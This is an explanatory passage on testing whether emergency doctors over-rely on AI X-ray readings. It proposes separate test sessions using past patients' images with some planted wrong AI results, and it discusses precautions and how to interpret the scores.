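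In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published laboratory experiments in which laypeople searched X-ray images of luggage. People missed more targets when targets were rare. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced these misses when targets became rare again, mainly by making people more willing to report a target. That is useful at an airport, where a false alarm usually leads to a bag search, but a similar shift in a hospital could lead to unnecessary scans or treatment.

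Hospitals can't copy the airport method directly. A false all-clear planted on a current patient's X-ray could delay treatment, and a false flag could lead a doctor to put a tube into a healthy chest. Some medical programmes already test people away from patients. In a scheme called PERFORMS, readers in Britain's breast screening programme judge sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes and then see how they did. An emergency department could do the same with AI results attached, some of them wrong, as long as it takes several precautions:

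- Use X-rays of past patients whose diagnosis is certain, and remove their names.
- Never change the AI's output for a current patient.
- Show the test cases in a separate program that can't order treatment or write to a patient's record.
- Schedule the check when doctors are not responsible for waiting patients.
- Explain every planted error before the doctor leaves the session.
- Keep the results out of the logs that the hospital uses to monitor the real tool.

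Doctors will know they are taking a test and may be more careful than on a night shift. Hiding the test cases among real ones would avoid this, but a doctor might then spend time on an invented patient while a real one waits, or phone a colleague about a case that doesn't exist. The separate test is safer, and the hospital can still detect a decline by repeating it under the same conditions with new cases of similar difficulty.

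As in training, most of the wrong results in the check should be real mistakes by the hospital's own tool, and the check should also include plenty of right results. The hospital could show each X-ray to a random half of the doctors without the AI result and to the rest with it. If 80% of doctors find a collapsed lung without the AI result, but only 50% find it after a false all-clear, the AI's mistake has lowered the detection rate by 30 percentage points. The hospital can then see whether this drop is smaller after training.

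The results are more useful for judging the department's safeguards than for ranking doctors. A doctor who catches four of five planted errors scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%. If 30 doctors each judge five planted errors, the department has 150 decisions. Managers should tell staff in advance that they will not use individual scores for discipline, since doctors who fear for their jobs may protect themselves by flagging everything.
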